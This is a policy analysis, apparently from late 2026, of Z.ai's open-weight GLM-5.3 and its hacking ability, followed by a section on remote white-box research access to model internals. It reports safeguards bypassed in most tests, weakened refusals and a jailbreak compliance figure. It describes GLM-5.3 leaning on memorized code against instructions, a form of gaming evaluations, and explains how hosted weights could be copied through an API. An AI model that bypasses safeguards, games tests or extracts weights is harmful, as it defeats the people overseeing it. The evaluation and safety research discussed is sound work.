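Anthropic expected other companies to match Claude Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. On 14 August 2026, little more than four months after Anthropic announced that model, the Beijing company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) announced GLM-5.3, which did about as well as Mythos Preview in one of Anthropic's tests of building exploits. Z.ai intended to publish the weights. But it warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would wait two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

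GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face turned to during the July attack. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai attributed all the new model's gains to post-training, the further training a developer gives a model that can already predict text. It wrote that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". This was only partly a surprise, because Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that Z.ai wanted a model that could find flaws and got one that was also much better at exploiting them.

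Z.ai's published scores fit that account:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: trigger known flaws in source code | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench: progress towards a working exploit | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym: exploits completed, six-hour budget | 39 | 130 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

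These models now score nearly the same on CyberGym. GLM-5.3 improved far more on the two exploit tests but still scored well below the closed models. The ExploitGym comparison is only approximate, because Z.ai lists only GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max as models it tested itself, and it adjusted the time limit for each model's speed.

### What waited and what did not

According to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*, customers could use the model through Z.ai's API and coding products from the first day. Z.ai held back the weights and the most sensitive cyber functions. KrASIA reported that selected partners and verified users got those functions first, under a "trusted access" programme.

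*GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method*, by the Italian technology company noze, dates the release of the weights to 25 August, three days earlier than Z.ai had promised. If that date is right, the delay lasted 11 days. According to DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, while it was still holding back the larger model's. Flash has 321 billion parameters, compared with the larger model's 753 billion. Anthropic later used Flash to build a working browser exploit, so the delay did not cover everything an attacker might want.

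It is unclear what the partners found. Z.ai's model card describes its benchmark methods in detail but does not report the partners' results or any changes Z.ai made in response. Z.ai had announced a release date but no condition the model had to meet first.

The licence for GLM-5.3 closely follows the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model, but adds one condition. A company that sells access to models and, together with its affiliates, takes in more than $10 billion over 12 months must pass a security review by Z.ai before using GLM-5.3 commercially. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The condition applies to large cloud companies, which can monitor their customers, but not to a criminal who runs the model on rented hardware. Flash has the plain MIT licence. By 2 September, people had downloaded Flash about 441,000 times and the larger model about 94,000 times.

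### What two weeks could achieve

Maintainers took about two weeks on average to patch the serious open-source flaws that Anthropic reported to them. A two-week delay therefore leaves no time to find, confirm and report a flaw beforehand, or for users to install the patch afterwards. Across all projects, maintainers made 532 repairs between 22 May and 2 November by Anthropic's count, or only about 45 every two weeks.

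Z.ai had a far longer list of flaws. It said its models and Chinese security teams had together found 2,436 in 269 open-source projects. When it announced GLM-5.3, it had disclosed 53, about 2%, and was keeping the rest secret while it notified the projects. Even if every maintainer had received a report on 14 August, the customary 90-day disclosure period would have run until 12 November, 79 days after the weights came out. Some maintainers will have patched sooner, but anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3 could search the same projects with a model at least as good as those that had found the flaws.

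Checking candidate flaws also takes people's time. noze's *GLM-5.3: new post-training and cyber benchmarks* (2026) reports that in the CyberGym paper, 759 crashes led to only 9 confirmed zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maintainers). Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. The scans could help maintainers for much longer than the two-week delay, but they also add to the reports maintainers have to handle.

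Strengthening the safeguards during the delay made sense for the hosted model but could do much less for the downloadable one. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the weights.

But a short delay can give independent testers time to publish a warning. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. In between, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tested the model and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), four days before the deadline. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, 23 days after the weights were released.

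### Outside tests of GLM-5.3

CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far and estimated that it was around four months behind the leading US systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. To make such comparisons, CAISI combines results from many tasks into one score. On the scale it used for Kimi K3, a gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. In simplified form, for a model with score s and a task of difficulty d:

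p / (1 − p) = 10^((s − d)/400)

Here p is the chance of solving the task. A model that solves half the tasks at a given difficulty would solve about 91% of them if its score rose by 400 points.

Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, concluded that the model significantly increases what malicious actors can do, though they added that defenders can benefit too. On ExploitBench, which uses flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, as reported by Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Those rates are 12.2% and 13.7%. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be:

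√(2 × 0.129 × 0.871 / 410) ≈ 2.3 percentage points

The gap of 1.5 points is smaller than that, so this test cannot distinguish the two models. Repeated attempts on the same flaws are not really independent, which makes the uncertainty larger.

In July, the British and American institutes ran the same benchmark on Kimi K3. The model did not gain the ability to run an attacker's own code, the most severe outcome, in any of its 41 tasks. DeepLearning.AI's article cited this as a sign that alarm about open models might exceed the threat. That was a fair reading in August, but Anthropic's results for GLM-5.3 have made it out of date.

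In a more realistic exercise, Anthropic's researchers worked with GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws. The model combined several in a browser into an exploit that could read files on a visitor's computer. In another test, Flash received public information about two known flaws, one of them recently disclosed in Chrome. Flash produced an exploit after eight hours of work and 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40. This test should worry companies that install patches slowly more than the first, because publishing a flaw's details now gives attackers a cheap starting point.

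The safeguards did little to prevent this. Simple techniques bypassed them in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests, and the researchers also weakened the model's refusals while preserving most of its ordinary abilities.

Anthropic has an interest in these findings because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3 and because the findings support its decision to withhold Mythos Preview. It also reported that the same simple techniques failed against its safeguarded Claude models. This is a useful comparison of the products, but it is weak evidence of how they would hold up against determined attackers. The central finding is easier to believe because other sources roughly support it. Z.ai's own ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3 is 54.4, near the 57.2 that Mosk cites from a US government evaluation of Mythos Preview.

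Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found that GLM-5.3 trailed the newest closed models by a wider margin. It tested the model on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents, each requiring a series of dependent steps in a simulated network. GLM-5.3 refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, and Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* mentions another closed-model result of 12 out of 12. Because the scenarios were not identical, the scores show that closed models have a large lead but not its exact size.

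Irregular also found a reason to distrust some high scores. In a test described in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026), the company planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, GLM-5.3 had drawn on memorized code. Having memorized the original program helps a model spot a planted change, but it would help much less with a flaw that was already in the original. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular told it not to. Irregular had also seen closed models use memorized code.

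Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used GLM-5.3 to look for real software flaws and built a web page that could take files from a Firefox user's computer if the user merely visited it. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes this work in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) and notes that an attacker would still have to bring victims to the page. He is right, but criminals are already practised at luring victims, and building the exploit used to require much rarer skills.

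### How far behind are open-weight models?

Published estimates of the capability lag range from four to seven months:

| Measure | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on cyber tests | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 on cyber tests | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | About fifteen cyber benchmarks, mostly of building exploits | 6 to 7 months |
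| Epoch AI, general index | The best open-weight models since January 2026, on general ability | 4 months on average |

To calculate a lag, a tester usually looks for the earliest closed model that did about as well:

lag = release date of the open model − release date of the matching closed model

How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in cyber depends heavily on the tasks. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier on 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill. On a simulated 32-step attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. The institute gives the longer attack less weight because it had fewer tests of that kind. It also could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it was bad at sustaining a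 long plan.

The evidence is mixed on whether the choice of subject explains the rest. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched the model's cyber ability to Claude Opus 4.6 from February and its overall ability to GPT-5.2 from December, so open models appeared to lag less in hacking than overall. Epoch AI's two indices show the opposite. This disagreement probably has more to do with how each organisation chooses and combines its tests than with how hacking skill spreads.

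Large jumps between closed models also make the lag harder to interpret. Suppose the best closed models came out in February and April, and the April model was much better. An open model released in August that equals the April model has a lag of four months. If it falls slightly short, the latest model it matches is the February one and the lag becomes six months, although an attacker would barely notice the difference. UK AISI warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the big jumps that closed models made in April, and within weeks GLM-5.3 had repeated at least part of one.

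The gap had already narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that UK AISI measured through most of 2025. It may be slightly narrower than the latest figures suggest, because the institute did not tune its setup to get the most out of each open model, as a skilled attacker might.

### A head start of 140 days

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Counting to 25 August gives:

23 + 31 + 30 + 31 + 25 = 140 days

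That is 20 weeks. Z.ai's delay accounts for the last 11 days, and Anthropic's restriction for most of the rest. Some launch partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before April, while the organisations that joined on 2 June had it for at most 84 days.

Much of that time was needed for writing and installing patches. If a patch takes the average two weeks and users need the 30 days that Anthropic normally allows for installing it, an organisation that joined in June had 84 − 44 = 40 days to find, confirm and report flaws. A launch partner counting from April had 96 days. Large companies could probably make good use of three months on their own code, but the open-source repair figures show that little of the wider backlog was cleared.

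The period was still useful because, by the time attackers who had to wait for downloadable weights could get them, partners had fixed thousands of software flaws and security teams had seen public evidence of what such a model could do. But a company that starts preparing only when a closed laboratory announces a dangerous ability should now plan on having four or five months, and some of its suppliers will need most of that time.

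### The disclosures of October 2026

Two months after the weights came out, a wave of serious software flaws became public, including one known as PHP2Shell and others in GitLab, a platform where developers store and manage code. Some people called the episode "Black October". According to Lambert, the Wall Street Journal reported that security responders were under strain, and at the end of the month the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals over a suspected theft.

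It is easy to treat all this as a single event, but a disclosed flaw is not an attack. An attack means that someone exploited a flaw, which may be old or newly found. The evidence connecting either of them to open-weight models varies a great deal:

| Event | What happened | Connection to open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's list, August | Researchers found 2,436 flaws | Direct, by Z.ai's own account |
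| Epoch AI's Firefox test | Researchers built an exploit | Direct: they used GLM-5.3 |
| Automated attack on Taiwan's government, August | Attack | Possible: it used open-source AI agents, but came before GLM-5.3's weights |
| PHP2Shell and GitLab, October | Flaws became public | None established |
| Binance, October | Suspected theft | None established |

The security company Dream reported the attack on Taiwan, according to Axios. An open-source agent is software that directs a model's actions, and it can work with closed or open models, so the report alone does not show that the attackers used open weights. The Binance incident does not show a new kind of harm either, since thieves have been robbing cryptocurrency companies for years.

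The timing gives some reason to doubt that GLM-5.3 caused the October disclosures. A researcher who disclosed a flaw in late October after the customary 90 days would have reported it to the vendor in late July, before Z.ai announced the model. Flaws that vendors patched more quickly could still have been found with GLM-5.3. But defenders had been searching for flaws with Mythos Preview since spring, and other closed models had improved, so a surge of disclosures in autumn would not have been surprising even without any open weights.

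Better evidence would come from attackers' own systems or from records of which tools people used to find the flaws. An increase in attacks exploiting unpublished flaws would be more worrying than an increase in disclosures, though it would not reveal which model the attackers had used. People who run open weights privately leave no logs with a developer, so investigators may never identify the model behind some attacks. The lack of a proven link is therefore less reassuring for open models than for closed ones.

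### Would an open-weight Mythos have been "fine"?

A few weeks before the disclosures, Lambert had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He reasoned that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level of ability, and that little had visibly changed more than a month after its release. He expected more security incidents, but as an acceleration of an existing trend rather than a sudden leap in danger. He also thought that events could now test the prediction made by critics of open weights, and that the critics would probably prove wrong.

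He was responding to strongly worded warnings. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, had said it would be "an actual disaster" if the model reached criminals or hostile states. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted chaos, and Anthropic had warned that the effects on economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

When Lambert returned to the question on 30 October, he largely stood by his argument but admitted that he was nervous about it and no expert in cybersecurity. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for a costly change in how the whole industry works with software, and he gave more credit to those in the AI safety community who had soberly predicted a period of instability. He still distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure failing, and he saw evidence only of the first.

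Lambert is right that GLM-5.3 provides a real test, which the GPT-2 debate never had. But GLM-5.3 was released in August, after defenders had used a comparable model to repair software for 140 days. If Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April, attackers would have had them before almost any of that work was done. A quiet month after GLM-5.3 could mean that the head start worked or that it was never necessary, and Lambert's evidence cannot show which. A month is also a short test, because intruders often try to remain undetected for much longer.

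Others thought the threat had arrived before GLM-5.3. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, puts less weight on which model is best at hacking. Cybercrime involves many jobs, from breaking in to selling access and moving money, and he argues that a model criminals run privately could help with most of them. One person could manage several AI agents with no developer watching. An attacker can also tolerate a weaker model's failures if each attempt costs little. UK AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) had already reported in June that security researchers had similar worries about GLM-5.2.

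Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave a related warning on 17 August, saying he expected open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He has the same kind of commercial interest as Anthropic, and OpenAI's own closed models had broken into Hugging Face a month earlier.

Brockman ("accelerate") and Lambert ("acceleration") disagree less than their tone suggests, mainly about how bad an acceleration would be and whether defenders can keep up with it. An article in Lawfare, which covers national security law, goes further, calling keeping such models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It recommends that governments spend less effort on guardrails and export bans and more on securing their own and private systems. That advice is sound whichever side is right, but delay can still help, because securing those systems takes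 time and 140 days provides some of it.

### How governments test Chinese open-weight models

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to study frontier models from China and publish the results, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. That evaluation tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

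CAISI now works faster, and its conclusions have become less comfortable for American developers. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had presented the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates". In July 2026 CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in cybersecurity, and two weeks later it published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with its British counterpart. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so the comparison does not show what an ordinary customer could obtain.

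CAISI's rankings of foreign models call for caution because its mandate includes supporting American leadership in AI. Its recent findings are still believable, because they show Chinese developers only slightly behind and catching up, and Britain's institute reached similar results.

These tests help CAISI warn companies about a Chinese model, but they don't give the US government a way to stop the developer from publishing the weights. In August, Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. The government could enforce rules on American companies that use or host these models, but the rules would not affect criminals who already have copies.

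The Chinese government does not appear to have published a comparable assessment of GLM-5.3. It may have tested the model privately, and Z.ai did work with security teams in China, but outsiders don't know what an official test would cover or whether a bad result could have delayed the release of the weights. The only publicly known delay was Z.ai's own decision. After Irregular's report, Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, was among those who called for stronger safeguards in China's AI industry.

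## Remote research access to model internals

Once Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights, any scientist who could afford the hardware for a 753-billion-parameter model could examine its internals. Outside researchers can't do this with a closed model, whatever their budget, because the developer keeps the weights. Remote white-box access could in principle solve both problems by letting researchers send experiments to someone else's computers, where the weights stay, and receive the results.

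Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) set out the idea of letting people use a model under controls instead of giving them the files. Bucknall and Trager (2023) then examined which research needs which kind of access, and called for research APIs that reveal more than commercial ones do. Northeastern University developed the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), an attempt at such a service, with a $9 million grant from the US National Science Foundation. Researchers can use it for free to read and change the internal computations of large models. It hosts only open-weight models, so it reduces hardware costs but provides no evidence yet on whether outsiders can safely work on secret weights.

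### What black-box tests miss

An auditor with black-box access has to find problems by trying prompts. If a model misbehaves on a fraction p of all prompts, the chance that n randomly chosen prompts all miss the problem is:

P(miss) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model misbehaves on one prompt in a million, 10,000 random tests have a 99% chance of missing it. Auditors can improve their odds by choosing prompts carefully, but they still need some idea of what to look for. With white-box access, they can use the model's gradients to work out which changes to a prompt would make the misbehaviour more likely.

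*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) makes the general case for giving auditors more access. In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, Bau (2024) cites it as a survey of the safety research that commercial APIs hinder.

Work on refusals supports the argument. Thinking Machines credits researchers who could study open weights directly with what is known about the weakness of refusals. It cites the attack strings found on Vicuna, the single direction that controls refusal, and a 2024 study by Qi and colleagues, which found that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer. This finding helps explain why an attacker who gets a model to begin with a compliant phrase can often get the rest. Black-box testers had already found many ways past refusals, so white-box access did more to explain this weakness than to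 reveal it. But developers need that explanation to train a more durable safeguard.

White-box access can also reveal things a model's answers don't show, as Heidari and colleagues' probes for test awareness did. Devbunova's objection to such probes still applies, so auditors need enough access to test competing explanations.

### How an experiment reaches a hosted model

Researchers use NDIF through NNsight, a free software package that works with PyTorch, a standard tool for building neural networks. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, illustrate it with a small experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. The prompt is "The truth is the", and the researcher wants to see what happens if she forces three neurons in one layer to become highly active. If hⱼ is the normal activation of neuron j, the experiment replaces it with:

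h′ⱼ = 10 for neurons 394, 5490 and 8929, and h′ⱼ = hⱼ for all others

The researcher registers for a key to the service. She then downloads the model's structure, without its weights, from Hugging Face. This lets her code refer to a particular layer as if the model were on her own computer.

When she runs the code, NNsight records her instructions as an "intervention graph" instead of carrying out the experiment immediately. The graph is a diagram of operations that shows where each one connects to the model. Some connections read a value from the model, and others write a new value into it. Her graph would contain instructions to write 10 into three places and to save the model's output. NNsight can check on her computer that the sizes of the arrays of numbers match, which catches many errors before she sends anything.

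The graph must not contain loops. A researcher can use layer 10's output to change layer 20, but not the reverse during the same pass, because layer 20 depends on layer 10.

NNsight converts the graph to a text file and sends it to NDIF. A router passes it to the processors that already hold the model. The largest models are split across several processors, and each receives the whole graph but handles only its share of the weights. The processors run the model and carry out the researcher's instructions at the points she specified. NDIF then stores the values she asked to save, and NNsight downloads them to her computer. In this example, the altered model completes the sentence with "lie" instead of "truth".

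A common technique called activation patching shows why it helps to do the calculations on the server. Researchers use it to find out which part of a model is responsible for an answer. Given the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should answer "Mary". The researcher runs this prompt, saves the activations at one layer, and inserts them while the model processes a similar sentence whose correct answer is "John". She then measures:

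effect = (score for "Mary" − score for "John") with the patch − (the same difference) without it

A large effect means the layer carries information that determines the name. NDIF can calculate the effect on its own machines and return a single number, whereas Petals, an earlier service, has to send activations to the researcher's computer and back. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found NDIF much faster than Petals for this task. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, NDIF was also faster than loading the model on a university cluster, because NDIF keeps its models loaded.

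Many people can share one copy of a model at the same time because each experiment changes the calculation only for the person who sent it. Storing the experiment's graph in a text file also makes the work easier to reproduce, since another researcher can send the same graph to the same weights.

### Who uses NDIF

The hosted models range from GPT-J, with about 6 billion parameters, to Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and an image generator. Researchers can request some copies of models saved during training, which lets them study how a behaviour developed.

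The hardware is modest by industry standards. NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* lists one machine with eight Nvidia H200 processors and six machines with four older A40 processors each. The eight H200s have about 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total. Llama 3.1 405B needs at least 810 gigabytes at its original precision, which leaves little room for another large model. NDIF marks Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot" and the two largest models as "warm", which probably means researchers have to wait for the larger ones to load.

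NDIF doesn't appear to publish the number of people who run experiments. It reports more than 100 universities and laboratories, and its online forum has more than 1,200 members, but people can join the forum without using the service. NDIF lists 32 papers in one place and claims more than 110 in another. The larger figure includes research with either NDIF or NNsight, which anyone can run on their own hardware, so 32 may be closer to the number that used the remote service.

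The research covers basic questions about how models work. *NDIF*, a conference poster from the project, mentions studies of how models represent the same concept in different languages, how they process sentences, and whether they can reason about other people's beliefs.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues showed the need for such a service by surveying 184 papers. Of the surveyed papers since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. Much better open-weight models were already available, and the authors attributed some of the gap between the models studied and those available to the cost and difficulty of running the better ones. The poster still cites this survey, so it is unclear how much NDIF has narrowed the gap.

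Access also depends on where a researcher works. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the government-funded computers are for researchers and educators with a US affiliation or collaborator. The software is available worldwide, and a German-led team used it to build a European version. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-week trial in which 16 of 29 applicants, from seven countries, shared a server with eight GPUs. The largest model had about 70 billion parameters and occupied five of the GPUs.

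By the last week, the researchers were sending more than 700 requests on the busiest day, and the server processed most of them. The researchers rated the service 4.2 out of 5 for ease of use, but activations took a long time to download, and models spread across several processors sometimes crashed. The trial suggests that a university can run a small service without a national budget, but with only 16 users, who had relevant expertise, it was a weak test of how well the service would cope with public use.

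### What closed developers offer

OpenAI and Anthropic's main programmes for outside researchers give them free credits for the ordinary API, which is the same access that anyone in a supported country can buy.

| Programme | Access | Who qualifies | How access can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDIF | White-box access to open-weight models | Researchers and educators with a US affiliation or collaborator | NDIF can stop hosting a model, but the weights remain public |
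| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 of API credits for public models | Researchers at academic or research organisations, and non-profits doing research | Credits expire after a year, and OpenAI can suspend accounts |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Usually $1,000 of API credits for standard models | Researchers working on safety topics Anthropic considers a high priority | Anthropic can act against accounts that break its usage policy |
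| OpenAI's hosted fine-tuning | Training variants of closed models | Since July 2026, only organisations that have recently used a fine-tuned model | No new training after 6 January 2027 |
| Tinker | Hosted fine-tuning of open-weight models | Customers and grant recipients | Thinking Machines can revoke it |

OpenAI invites proposals on how its models work "mechanistically" and which concepts they use. API credits are poorly suited to this work because they let a researcher look for clues in a model's answers, but not train a probe on its activations or patch one layer. She could do both with gpt-oss-20b on NDIF, but her results might not hold for OpenAI's much stronger closed models.

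Anthropic's programme has the same limit. *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) explains that it excludes non-public models, which Anthropic reserves for a "very limited number" of partners who test models before release. It doesn't offer fine-tuning either. Anthropic gets thousands of applications a month and reviews them on the first Monday. It can reject an application for any reason, and it doesn't explain individual decisions or reply to unsuccessful applicants. This process is understandable for free credits, since rejected researchers can still pay for the API, but it would be a more serious problem if it decided who could study the weights.

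Some larger schemes mainly help scientists use AI as a tool, for example to analyse data, and don't help them examine the model itself. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026) reported that OpenAI would give 100,000 researchers free access to ChatGPT's advanced features, starting with 10,000 at a limited number of universities. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, grants approved after 16 November include ChatGPT Plus, one of the company's ordinary subscriptions. Under its *AI for Science Program Rules*, Anthropic offers API credits to researchers it selects "in its sole discretion".

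Fine-tuning used to give outsiders somewhat deeper access to OpenAI's closed models. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI stopped offering it to organisations that had never used it, and on 2 July it also excluded those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the remaining customers will be unable to start new training from 6 January 2027, though they can keep running their existing fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the base models. Once new training ends, outsiders will no longer be able to use the service for experiments like Montoya and colleagues' on unspoken test awareness.

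Tinker, from Thinking Machines, offers more freedom on a different set of models. According to InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025), users send short Python commands while the company manages the processors. Users can supply their own data and training method, including the formula that defines success. Thinking Machines' *Tinker* announces research grants starting at $5,000. Early recipients included a Stanford laboratory that fine-tunes chemistry models.

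Thinking Machines argues that hosted fine-tuning, such as its Tinker service, provides most of the benefits of open weights with less risk, because the host can monitor users and cut them off. This control has limited value for models that users can also download, since someone who loses access can continue elsewhere. It would matter more if Tinker offered a model whose developer had not released the weights. Thinking Machines plans to offer such access as one stage of a gradual release, which also includes white-box access for vetted safety researchers. The company has not yet published the criteria for either kind of access.

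Researchers can publish more easily under these programmes than OpenAI's GPT-2 partners could, because those partners needed the company's written approval. NDIF only asks researchers to cite it and tell the team about their papers. OpenAI directs applicants to a sharing and publication policy, while Anthropic lists no condition on publishing in its programme description. Developers have less reason to control papers based on public API access, because they could hardly stop a paying customer from writing a similar paper. They would probably set stricter terms for white-box access to a secret model.

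### Suspended accounts and retired models

Safety researchers often have to do things that look like misuse. Someone studying jailbreaks may send hundreds of harmful requests to find out which ones work, and this can trigger the same enforcement as a real attack. Anthropic doesn't exempt researchers in its programme from its usage policy. It acts when the share of an account's prompts that violate the policy reaches a set threshold, which a jailbreak study could easily reach.

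Anthropic offers two ways around this. Researchers who specialise in jailbreaks can apply to a programme that pays for reports of flaws, and those who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that employee to seek an exemption. The second route favours people the company already knows. Anthropic has tried to widen that group through a fellowship, but it described a first cohort of only 10 to 15 people, who would work with its staff for six months. Critics with no contacts at the company face the greatest risk of losing access, although their findings may be the most independent.

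OpenAI also holds researchers to its usual policies. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* tells researchers who think they were suspended by mistake to appeal. An appeal may restore the account, but only after the study has stopped. A safe harbour would be better, because the company would promise in advance not to suspend or sue people who follow agreed rules for good-faith research. A promise not to sue would be of little use alone, because researchers could still lose access to the model. Researchers who work on downloaded weights avoid the risk of suspension, but they still have to comply with the law and the licence.

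Getting credits can also take months. OpenAI reviews applications in March, June, September and December, and successful applicants usually get their credits four to six weeks after the review ends. A researcher who applies in early April might wait until August. She can pay for the API herself in the meantime, but OpenAI says it particularly wants to support people with little money.

The model may have changed or disappeared by the time a researcher finishes her work. OpenAI announced in April 2026 that it would shut down a group of older model versions. Anthropic lets researchers apply for access to certain retired models at normal prices, which helps anyone checking an old result. However, it grants access only in special cases, and a paper's critics might not qualify.

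### Could a service like NDIF host secret weights?

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think that closed developers could adopt their approach. Anthropic has already built a similar internal system, Garçon, which lets employees inspect and modify large models on remote computers. Since the company already knows how to build such a system, the harder problem is giving access to people who don't work there.

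Garçon lets researchers run any code they like, so sharing one copy of a model is unsafe and each user needs a separate copy. At the prices Solaiman and colleagues used, ten copies of Llama 3.1 405B at reduced precision would need about $2 million worth of processors, compared with $200,000 for one shared copy. NDIF makes sharing safer by accepting only intervention graphs. But so far it has had no secret weights that a failure could expose, so its record is weak evidence of how well it would resist a determined thief.

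Blocking direct access to the weights would not be enough. Many parts of a language model multiply a list of inputs x by a table of weights W:

y = Wx

If a user can choose the inputs and read the outputs, she can set one input to 1 and the others to 0. The output is then one column of the table. She could copy the whole table by repeating this for every input, without opening the file that contains it.

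Bau's answer is to limit how much data can leave. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2,000 gigabytes. Suppose that all users together can download 10 gigabytes a day. The time needed to copy the model is:

2,000 ÷ 10 = 200 days

A thief would have to use everyone's allowance for more than six months, and the operator should notice. But if the thief could first compress the weights to four bits each, the theft would take only 50 days under the same limit. Operators would therefore have to set the limit based on the size of a compressed copy.

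A strict limit also restricts honest research. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, and each passes on 16,384 activations for every token. Saving them all for a 1,000-token text would produce about 4 gigabytes, so two or three such texts would use up the daily allowance in this example. Bau expects researchers to avoid the problem by doing their analysis on the server and downloading only the results. This suits activation patching, but the host must then also provide computing power for the analysis.

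Download limits can't stop leaks of harmful information that takes up little space. A string that defeats a model's safeguards may be only a few dozen tokens long, and the direction that controls refusal would take up about 32 kilobytes for a model as wide as Llama 3.1 405B. A researcher with access to gradients could find an attack on the hosted model that also works on the version sold to the public. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that greater transparency could help people exploit a model's weaknesses.

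A developer could reduce this risk by vetting researchers and checking their results before they leave the server. But checking results would also let the developer see embarrassing findings early and perhaps delay them. Bau suggests a neutral host that doesn't compete with the developer or its customers. As long as the developer couldn't overrule it, such a host could screen results for dangerous details without a commercial reason to suppress criticism.

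The developer would then have to trust the host with its weights. Confidential computing could make this easier. It uses processors that keep data encrypted in memory and can prove which program they are running, so even the host's staff should not be able to read the weights. It could also hide a researcher's test questions from the developer, who might otherwise train the next model on them. But it protects only what happens inside the machine, so someone still has to decide which experiments to allow and which results researchers may take away.

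## Vetted auditors inside closed laboratories

NDIF lets many researchers study models that anyone can download. OpenAI and Anthropic have started more cautiously with their closed models, admitting a few vetted auditors who can read internal records and question staff. The best-documented case is an inquiry at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

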